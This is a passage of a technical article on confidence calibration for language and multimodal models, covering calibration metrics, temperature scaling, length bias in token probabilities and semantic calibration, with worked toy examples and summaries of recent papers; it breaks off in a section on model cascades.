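# Confidence calibration for open-ended text and multimodal models: length bias and semantic uncertainty

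## What token-level calibration measures and what it assumes

Confidence calibration is how closely a predictive model's confidence in its outputs matches how often those outputs are right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Machine-learning researchers developed the idea mainly for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of categories. With calibrated confidence, a doctor can act on a diagnosis that has a 95% chance of being right, and will probably order another test if the chance is 55%.

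A language model assigns a probability to each token, a small piece of text, but a person who asks a question wants to know how likely the answer is to be true. Two problems make this hard to infer from token probabilities. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities whether or not they are right, which is one form of length bias. A model can also split its probability among many wordings of the same answer. Semantic uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains when differences in wording are ignored. Multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, have additional sources of error.

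### From logits to the probability of a sentence

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Most classifiers end with the same formula. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a language model can be treated as a classifier, with the text so far as the input and the vocabulary as the classes. Predicting one token is therefore ordinary classification with a very large number of classes. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured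 Prediction*, used vocabularies of 5,000 tokens for speech recognition and 40,000 for translation.

A whole answer takes many such predictions, each of which depends on the tokens already written. The chain rule of probability links them. For an answer y of L tokens to a prompt x, the sequence probability is a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)

Every factor is at most 1, so the product never increases as the answer gets longer. The usual remedy is the length-normalised probability, P(y | x)^(1/L), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Malinin and Gales also normalise by length, because distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) than distributions over short ones.

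The example below uses three answers to the question "What is the capital of France?" The token probabilities are invented, and the end-of-answer token is assumed to have probability 1.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It's Paris | 0.15, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 0.30, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

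All three answers are correct and mean the same thing, but their sequence probabilities range from 0.13 to 0.50. Normalising by length moves the full-sentence answer from second to first in the ranking.

### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that set the terms for most later work, define perfect calibration by a condition on the predicted label Ŷ, the true label Y and the confidence P̂:

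P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If confidence is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Here are ten predictions, six right and four wrong, with three made-up confidence scores for each.

| Prediction | Verdict | Flat score | Inflated score | Graded score |
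|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
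| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. The inflated score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but every prediction it scores at 0.85 is wrong. The inflated score is easier to fix. With enough labelled examples, one can map 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, but no remapping of a constant score can distinguish prediction 3 from prediction 9. Accuracy guarantees neither calibration nor the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out that a predictor can get every answer right and still have a high calibration error, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest.

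The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

For the inflated score, six predictions are in a bin with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.95, and four are in a bin with accuracy 0 and confidence 0.85, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The analyst chooses the number of bins (Guo and colleagues used 15), and that choice can change the ECE.

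AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The graded score orders 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that AUROC works with scores on any scale, while ECE needs numbers between 0 and 1 that can be read as probabilities. Raw log-probabilities can therefore be evaluated with AUROC, but they must be converted before ECE can be calculated.

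The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) also judges a ranking, by what one gains from acting on it. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, set out the steps. Sort the outputs by uncertainty, reject a share α of the most uncertain, and take the mean quality Q(α) of the rest. Let α grow and measure the area A under the resulting curve. Then compare that area with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst output first:

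PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the score rejects good outputs before bad ones. Kumar and colleagues tested six parsers, programs that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning, and estimated uncertainty from disagreement among each parser's candidate graphs. The best parser averaged a PRR of 0.265, but another parser's PRR fell below zero once the number of candidates reached ten.

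One advantage of PRR over AUROC, as *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) notes, is that it works with any numerical measure of output quality, such as a translation score, and doesn't require outputs to be marked simply right or wrong. Its weakness is that researchers compute it over different portions of the rejection curve, which changes the result. The 2025 paper stops at 50% rejection because few applications can discard more than half of their outputs. *ReDAct* (2026) also stops at 50%, arguing that heavy rejection inflates the quality of what remains. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% of the curve on one speech dataset and the first 30% on another, to match how common hallucinations are in each. For the graded score in the table, summing the quality gain after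 each rejection gives a PRR of 0.45 over the whole curve, 0.39 up to 50% rejection and 0.33 up to 30%.

Malinin and Gales use yet another curve, which tracks the errors left in the full set as a human supplies the correct output for every rejected item. When outputs are judged only right or wrong and the whole curve is used, this version of PRR equals 2 · AUROC − 1, or 0.42 for the graded score. Consistent with this, Amit and colleagues found PRR and AUROC almost perfectly correlated on their benchmark and reported only AUROC. Comparing PRRs across papers requires checking the cut-off and the kind of curve each one uses.

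### Fitting one temperature

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were mostly overconfident, and that a very small correction removed most of the error. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T before the softmax:

p_T(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Raising the temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and lowering it below 1 sharpens it. With T = 2, the toy probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's top choice and accuracy stay the same.

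To choose T, one takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and minimises the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label:

L(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_T(y_i | x_i)

Suppose a model answers ten two-option questions, always with a logit gap of 3 in favour of its choice, and gets eight right. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.95, but its accuracy is 0.80. Temperature scaling divides the logit gap by T. The log loss is lowest when the confidence equals 0.80, so 3/T = ln 4 and T = 2.16. This reduces the loss from 0.65 to 0.50 and the ECE from 0.15 to zero. Temperature scaling corrects the scale of a score but adds no information about which answers are wrong. Here, all ten predictions still share the same confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.5.

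Mattei and Loureiro show that the temperature is easy to fit because the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum, provided the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration examples. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the model's confidence to 100%. This is a real risk when the calibration set is small. One safeguard they give is to forbid temperatures below 1.

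Temperature scaling became popular because of the results in Guo and colleagues' paper. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a single temperature cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the calibration data. On a set of news articles where the ECE was already 0.85%, temperature scaling raised it slightly, to 0.91%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also used temperature scaling as a control, since differences in overall confidence between models can hide other trends in their calibration.

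### What the tools take for granted

Guo and colleagues' definitions apply when each input has a label Y from a list {1, …, K} and the model names one label. This assumes that the possible answers form a fixed list, the model makes one decision per input, exactly one label is right, and each prediction is judged either right or wrong. A multiple-choice question answered with a single letter meets all four assumptions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the extension to language models straightforward for single-token answers from a finite set, but less so for open-ended answers. The three answers about France illustrate the difficulty.

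The assumption of a fixed list fails even for the one-word answer "Paris". The model gives it a probability of 0.50, and most of the remaining probability goes to "It" and "The", which begin other ways of saying Paris. In a classifier over capital cities, the remainder would go to wrong answers such as Rome and Madrid. Together, the three wordings in the table hold 0.88 of the model's probability. If the model is right on 88% of questions like this one, a calibration test that used 0.50 as the confidence would find severe underconfidence, even though the token probabilities may match how often people begin an answer with each word. Mattei and Loureiro therefore distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether the answers to questions are right.

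Token-level calibration assumes that each question has one right label. This assumption fails when a correct answer can be worded in several ways. If the answer key holds "Paris" and the grader requires an exact match, "It's Paris" counts as wrong, and high confidence in it counts as a calibration error. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in translation, where one source sentence has several equivalent renderings. An alternative is to group outputs that give the same answer into a semantic class and add up their probabilities, but then a person or a program has to judge which outputs belong together.

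The assumption of one decision per input fails for "The capital of France is Paris." The model made seven decisions, most of which concern grammar or repeat the question. The least probable token is "The", at 0.30, which reflects a choice of phrasing. "Paris" has a probability of 0.97, given the words before it. This correct sentence therefore has three candidate confidences: 0.97 for the token that carries the answer, 0.82 for the length-normalised sequence and 0.25 for the product of all seven token probabilities. The definition of calibration gives no reason to prefer any of them.

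Temperature has the same problem. Language models apply T separately at each token, which differs from applying it once to the distribution over whole sentences. The latter would require a sum over every possible sentence. Mattei and Loureiro built a two-token toy model in which, over part of the range, lowering the per-token temperature makes the distribution over complete outputs more spread out. This cannot happen in a classifier, which makes only one decision, but in the toy model a lower temperature favours a first token after which the second is hard to predict.

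Suppose a model is asked for a paragraph about Marie Curie and writes that she was born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the chemistry prize in 1911 and died in 1943. The year of death should be 1934. A yes-or-no grade must either fail the whole paragraph for one error or pass it despite the error. "80% confident" is also ambiguous here, since it could mean the chance that the whole paragraph is free of error or the expected share of true claims. Grading each token does not solve the problem. Amit and colleagues give the example of a matrix product in which one entry should be 135. Token-by-token grading could give partial credit to −130, which is wrong, while a single grade for the whole matrix would ignore all the correct entries. They grade each entry separately, and the equivalent for a biography is to grade each factual claim.

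Questions about images add a source of error that text-only questions lack, because the model can misread the image. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, might be asked which city appears in a blurred photograph of Tokyo Tower. It may mistake the tower for the Eiffel Tower and answer "Paris" with a token probability of 0.97. That confidence would be justified if the photograph did show the Eiffel Tower. A different model might recognise Tokyo Tower but name the wrong city. Both answers would be marked wrong, and neither that label nor the probability of the final token shows whether perception or knowledge failed.

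## When calibrated tokens give calibrated answers

Suppose the right answer to a certain kind of question is "A A" in 60% of cases and "B B" in the other 40%. A model gives A a probability of 0.6 at the first position and 0.6 at the second, whatever the first token was. Each token prediction is calibrated, because A is the right token 60% of the time at both positions. Multiplying the two probabilities gives "A A" a probability of 0.36, although it is right 60% of the time.

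| Answer | How often it is right | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A A | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A B | 0 | 0.24 |
| B A | 0 | 0.24 |
| B B | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The model puts 0.48 of its probability on answers that never occur. A token-level test misses this because it compares the confidence of 0.6 with the overall frequency of A, without checking whether the second token fits the first. A model that always repeated its first token would pass the same test with half the log loss, 0.67 per answer instead of 1.35.

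Real language models do take earlier tokens into account. How well they do it over a whole answer has to be measured.

### Entropy drift in generated text

An early warning about long passages came from *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a model's log loss per word on human text with its entropy per word on text it generated. The two would be equal in a model that matched human text perfectly. The paper reported both as perplexities (the exponential of the average), roughly the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own. Perplexity also drifted upward for the other three models, from 28.1 to 34.7 for the least affected.

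Very small errors at each step can add up over a long text. Braverman and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that writes perfect text but has a 1-in-T chance at each word of switching permanently to random words, where T is the length of the text. For a text of 1,000 words, this flaw adds only about 0.001 per word to the log loss on human text, but the chance that the model has switched by the thousandth word is 63%.

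They also proved that fitting a single number can remove the mismatch. The method raises the probability of every complete passage to some power, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and picks the power that minimises the log loss on human text. This is temperature scaling over whole outputs, which is impractical to compute. Their alternative, which needs less computation, looks one word ahead and makes a word less likely if it would leave the next prediction very uncertain. With an LSTM, an older type of neural network, this correction lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points.

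Newer and larger models still drift. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested 19 base models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on continuing Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy was well above log loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer. On prose, the error shrank so slowly with scale that a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much training data, assuming a rate close to the one they measured. On code, a similar calculation gives a factor of about 2,000. They suggest that rare tokens are the cause. When a model writes something it saw only once in training, it has little data for predicting the next token, and prose has more of these rare items than code.

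Entropy drift shows that good next-token predictions don't guarantee good long texts, but it compares generated text with human writing and doesn't measure whether answers are right. The A-and-B model above passes the entropy test, since its entropy and log loss are both 1.35 per answer, yet its confidence in "A A" is 24 percentage points too low.

### Calibration over classes of answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple test answers directly, whatever their wording. They use a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and an output z and returns one of K classes. These can be semantic classes, such as all the outputs that answer "Paris". The probability of class k is

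π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all outputs z with B_x(z) = k

The most probable class, k*, counts as the model's answer, and π_x(k*) is its semantic confidence. With y as the reference answer, a model is B-confidence-calibrated if

P(B_x(y) = k* | π_x(k*) = c) = c, for every confidence level c

This is the condition that Guo and colleagues set for classifiers, with classes of outputs in place of labels.

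Whether a model is calibrated in this sense depends on B. If B reads only the first token of the A-and-B answers, class A has a probability of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, so the model is calibrated. The same holds if B reads only the second token. If B treats every two-token answer as its own class, the top class has a probability of 0.36 but is right 60% of the time, so the model is not calibrated. We can therefore infer little about calibration for one B from calibration for another. Nakkiran and colleagues ask which choices of B a model will be calibrated for after ordinary training.

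### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. One could lower its log loss with a rule that makes every output in the top class a little less likely whenever the confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no rule of this kind would lower its loss. Each rule is a function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every confidence level c. To apply it, one multiplies the probability of every output in the top class by e^τ(c), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

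They prove that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no such rule lowers its loss. The reasoning is short. Let r be 1 if the reference answer belongs to the top class and 0 if it doesn't. As one begins to apply the rule, the loss on a question changes at the rate

τ(c) · (c − r)

In a calibrated model, c − r averages zero at every confidence level, so a small adjustment τ does not lower the log loss. The loss is convex in τ, so a large adjustment does not lower it either. If the average is positive at some level, the model is overconfident there and a negative τ lowers the loss; if the average is negative, the model is underconfident and a positive τ lowers it.

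The A-and-B model fails the test when each answer is its own class. Multiplying the probability of "A A" by 2.67 (τ = 0.98) and rescaling raises it from 0.36 to 0.60 and lowers the log loss from 1.35 to 1.23. The adjusted model is calibrated in its top answer but still gives "A B" and "B A" a total probability of 0.30. Confidence calibration doesn't measure how a model spreads probability over the classes below the top one. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect training to calibrate the full distribution, because the set of rules it would have to satisfy is too large to learn.

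A more general theorem in the paper relates the size of the calibration error to how much the loss could still be reduced. For log loss, an average error of 0.10 means that some rule would lower the loss by at least 0.02 per answer. For an error of 0.03, the guaranteed reduction is only about 0.002. Training on log loss therefore puts much more pressure on large calibration errors than on small ones.

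### What a model must be able to predict before it writes

The equivalence doesn't imply that training will produce a calibrated model. Training adjusts next-token probabilities, whereas the rules above adjust the probabilities of whole answers. To make a Paris-type answer more likely, a model has to change its choice of first token, which requires some estimate of which answers each possible first token will lead to.

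Nakkiran and colleagues call these estimates intermediate confidences. After i tokens, the intermediate confidence g_i is the probability that the finished output will fall in the top class k*. Before the first token, g₀ is simply the semantic confidence. They prove that the adjusted probability of the next token is proportional to

p(z_i | x, z₁ … z_{i−1}) · [1 + (e^τ(c) − 1) · g_i]

In the A-and-B example, e^τ − 1 is 1.67. An initial A leads to "A A" with probability 0.6, and an initial B never does. The weights for the first token are therefore 0.6 × (1 + 1.67 × 0.6) = 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. After an initial A, a second A completes the answer, so its weight is 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.6, against 0.4 for B, and these rescale to 0.80 and 0.20. The probability of "A A" is then 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, as required. After an initial B, the probability of A at the second position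 stays at 0.6. The second token's probabilities therefore depend on the first token after the correction, although the two tokens were independent in the original model.

The paper says informally that a model "knows" its intermediate confidences if a small computation added to the model can produce them. This requires predicting how the model's own answers are likely to be distributed, but not which answer is right. The argument from this condition to calibration has three steps, and only the last has a full proof.

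| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model "knows" its intermediate confidences, it can easily learn the adjustment rules | Partly proved: a small circuit can carry out the rules, but it is a conjecture that training can find it |
| If the rules are easy to learn, pretraining leaves none that would lower the loss | Assumed: an earlier theorem supports a similar but weaker claim |
| If no rule lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved, in both directions |

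For their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues simplify the condition and predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. They leave out the intermediate confidences after the first token because, they reason, the prediction is probably hardest before the model has written anything.

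Strictly speaking, the theory also requires test questions to come from the distribution on which the model trained, but no model pretrains on a single set of trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common human misconceptions, and where miscalibration would not contradict their theory.

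### Base models on four sets of questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations with base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions:

- GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level maths problems
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
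- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen to be hard for language models

Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. Only the maths prompts used chain of thought.

For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1. For maths questions answered briefly or with chain of thought, they used a program to extract the final answer. Otherwise, they used Qwen3-14B, a post-trained language model, to reduce each response to a short answer and, on the factual questions, to judge which answers meant the same thing. The semantic confidence was the share of responses in the largest class of equivalent answers. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 0.70. They then checked that class against the reference answer to determine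 whether it was right. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that uses smooth weights instead of separate bins.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. The sentence examples varied their phrasing so that the same answer would appear in many wordings. This result supports the claim that a base model's probabilities can be well calibrated for the answer even when the wording is unpredictable.

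Calibration didn't depend much on size. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but those studies measured the probability of a single token. A weak model can be semantically calibrated if its answers are scattered enough that its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

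This record is better than that of the image classifiers Guo and colleagues tested, which were mostly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers train the models. Language-model developers watch the log loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while classifier developers care about the error rate and often keep training as the held-out log loss gets worse.

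The semantic confidences in these tests are estimates. With 50 samples, the estimated share of a class whose true share is 0.50 has a standard error of 0.07. Choosing the largest class also pushes the estimate upward when two classes are nearly tied. Errors of this size could hide small differences between well-calibrated models.

### What post-training changes

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. This is partly because the theory relies on log loss, whereas many post-training methods optimise something else. Log loss is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies.

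Suppose answer X is right for 60% of a group of questions and answer Y for the other 40%, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. Log loss is lowest when the model writes X 60% of the time and Y 40%. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, mixing the answers in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always writing X earns 0.60. Maximising this reward therefore drives semantic confidence to 1, although accuracy is only 0.60. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that reinforcement learning with such a reward degrades calibration because nothing penalises a confident wrong answer.

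To separate the effects of different training methods, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

- the base model
- a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses using log loss
- a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one and does not use a proper loss

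The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated, as the theory predicts. This comparison is cleaner than comparing base and post-trained models in general, since commercial post-training often combines several methods, but it covers only one family of models.

Other evidence is less favourable to supervised fine-tuning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning in every open model examined. It proposes using label smoothing during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in each token. A proper loss may not produce calibrated answers if the fine-tuning examples differ from the test questions, since the theory applies only to data like the training data. The results may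 also differ because the studies measure different things. Nakkiran and colleagues caution that earlier work on the harm from post-training does not always use their notions of confidence and calibration.

The paper's summary of this finding changed between versions. The abstract of the November 2025 preprint named "RL instruction-tuning" as the cause, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The abstract of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, names "instruction-tuning procedures" instead. The broader wording usefully covers DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. But it also covers supervised fine-tuning, and the supervised version of Mistral stayed fairly well calibrated.

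Entropy measurements are consistent with this overconfidence. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of generated text but raised the log loss on human text. In the largest models, entropy fell below log loss, the reverse of the drift in base models. The strength of this dependence on size varied between model families. Lowering the temperature of a base model similarly raised log loss. A lower-entropy model can write long, coherent text, but it covers less of the variety in human writing.

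### Why chain of thought makes base models underconfident

On maths problems, the same base models that were calibrated when they answered directly became miscalibrated when they reasoned first. The theory suggests that this happens because a model can't easily estimate, before it begins reasoning, how often it will reach each answer, so the condition for calibration fails. A model can predict its answer to "What is the capital of France?" before writing a token, but its answer to a long maths problem depends on calculations it has yet to write out. This explanation appears in the ICLR abstract but not in the preprint's. Chain of thought is useful for the same reason, because the extra steps let a model reach answers it couldn't produce immediately.

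The theory doesn't predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident. On GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, the base models were underconfident because of how the researchers define accuracy. They check whether the most common answer among the 50 responses is right, instead of grading each response separately.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 35 of 50 samples, and its mistakes scatter over many different wrong answers, so the right answer is easily the most common. If this happens on every question, the model's semantic accuracy is 100% but its semantic confidence is only 0.70. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often held only a modest share of the samples. In the example, 0.70 accurately estimates the chance that a single new response is right, but underestimates the chance that the most common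 answer is right.

Post-trained models using chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. Neither result shows how well semantic confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones after reasoning. Fitting a temperature may also reduce consistent over- or underconfidence. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (2025) investigates this for pretrained and fine-tuned models.

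Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly, by measuring how easily a model can learn to predict its own answers. For each GSM8K question, they collected 50 responses from a base model and kept only the final answers. They then used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to an existing model. They trained these weights to produce the collected answers, including the wrong ones, straight from the question. For chain-of-thought responses, this meant predicting the final answer without writing out the reasoning. The training needed no answer key because the targets were the model's own answers.

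They scored the result on held-out questions by how far the predictions fell short of the best possible:

gap = log loss of the LoRA predictions − semantic entropy of the original model

Semantic entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over answer classes, is the lowest log loss any predictor of those answers could reach. The LoRA version would have learned the distribution exactly if its log loss equaled the semantic entropy.

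The researchers ran this test on five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles. Where the gap was small, the original model was well calibrated, as the theory predicts. The large gaps and calibration errors came from the chain-of-thought runs and from the smallest model answering in full sentences. There were only 15 runs, all from one model family and one question set, so the correlation depends heavily on the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers, which also differ in other ways, such as length. The smallest model is stronger evidence, because it had trouble predicting its own answers and was poorly calibrated even without chain of thought.

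## How token probabilities are combined, and how length biases the result

Estimating semantic confidence from 50 sampled answers takes about 50 times as much compute as answering once. A score based on the token probabilities of a single answer takes much less, because the model already computes those probabilities when it generates the answer. A 30-token answer has 30 probabilities, which can be combined into one number in several ways. In the formulas below, p_l is the probability of the l-th token in an answer of L tokens.

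| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logs | Σ ln p_l | Logarithm of the sequence probability |
| Mean of logs | (1/L) Σ ln p_l | Logarithm of the length-normalised probability |
| Mean token entropy | (1/L) Σ H_l | Average spread of the next-token distributions |
| Quantile | α-quantile of p₁ … p_L | With α = 0, the lowest token probability |
| Weighted mean of logs | Σ w_l ln p_l, with Σ w_l = 1 | An average in which some tokens count more |

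H_l is the entropy at step l, −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v that the model could have written there. Mean token entropy therefore depends on tokens the model didn't choose, while the other scores use only the tokens in the answer. When Malinin and Gales used these scores to find bad outputs in English–German translation, the mean of logs reached a PRR of 0.46 and mean token entropy only 0.28. In speech recognition on clean recordings, the gap was much smaller, 0.66 against 0.61. They explain that a translator has many acceptable next words, so the entropy includes uncertainty that has little to do with the quality of the words chosen.

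### How length enters the arithmetic

Adding the logarithms of token probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Each probability is below 1, so the sum of logs falls with every token. If every token has the same probability of 0.98, a 10-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.82 and a 100-token answer has one of 0.13.

In most text, this drop is partly length bias and partly a real increase in the chance of error, depending on what the other 2% of each token's probability is assigned to. If the model is copying a string of digits and has an independent 2% chance of getting each one wrong, the longer string is much more likely to contain a mistake, and 0.13 is the right confidence. If the 2% is assigned to synonyms, the short and long answers are equally likely to be true, and the drop is entirely length bias.

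Taking the mean removes the automatic penalty, since both answers now score 0.98, but it creates a different problem when the uncertainty is concentrated in one place. Suppose one token has probability 0.3 and all the others have 0.99. For the entropy row, assume the remaining probability at each step goes to a single alternative.

| Score | 5-token answer | 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.29 | 0.18 |
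| Length-normalised probability | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Mean token entropy (in nats) | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Median token probability | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the doubtful token is the year in a claim about when Marie Curie died, the claim is just as uncertain in the long answer as in the short one. But the length-normalised probability rises from 0.78 to 0.97, because the long answer averages the doubtful token with 49 easy ones. The longer the answer, the more this averaging hides the doubt. Mean token entropy has the same weakness.

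The lowest token probability avoids this dilution but has a length bias of its own. Suppose 5% of tokens have low probabilities only because the model was choosing between synonyms. A 5-token answer has a 23% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 50-token answer has a 92% chance. The minimum will therefore make most long answers look doubtful, even if they contain no errors.

### From short translations to length normalisation

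Machine-translation researchers encountered length bias because it affected their translations. A translation system searches for an output with high probability, so a bias towards short outputs can make it choose a translation that leaves out part of the source sentence. Kenton Murray and David Chiang studied this in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). In *Language Model Cascades* (2024), Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues cite their work for the finding that a short, poor response can get a higher probability than a longer, better one. They suggest that, in addition to the effect of multiplying probabilities, each token probability is an imperfect estimate of the true one, and these errors compound as the sequence grows.

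Malinin and Gales normalised all their uncertainty measures by length and tested the effect of removing this step. Using their version of PRR, they compared the sum of token log-probabilities with their mean for outputs from ensembles of translation and speech-recognition models. Normalising raised the PRR from 0.56 to 0.69 on clean audiobook recordings, from 0.54 to 0.76 on harder audiobook recordings, and from 0.31 to 0.47 on English–German news translation. The largest gain, from 0.27 to 0.67, was on recordings of meetings, which differ from the audiobooks used to train the recognisers.

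These gains are probably partly due to how the researchers measured quality. They scored each transcript by its word error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of words in the reference, so a 40-word transcript with two errors gets the same score as a 20-word transcript with one. A per-word measure of quality naturally fits a per-token measure of confidence. If they had scored transcripts on whether they were free of errors, longer ones would have failed more often, and the sum of log probabilities would have been more likely to do well.

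Malinin and Gales mention one exception to the benefit of normalising. It must concern their task of recognising inputs unlike the training data, because normalising improved every measure they list for their other task, error detection. Output length can help identify such inputs, since a model given strange input may write unusually short or long text.

### Over-correction and quantile features

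Gupta and colleagues showed that averaging can reverse the bias. They studied cascades, in which a small model answers every question and passes the hard ones to a larger model. With classifiers, a cascade usually passes on a question when the small model's top probability is low. For text, they tested the sum and the mean of the token log probabilities instead, using two sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google.

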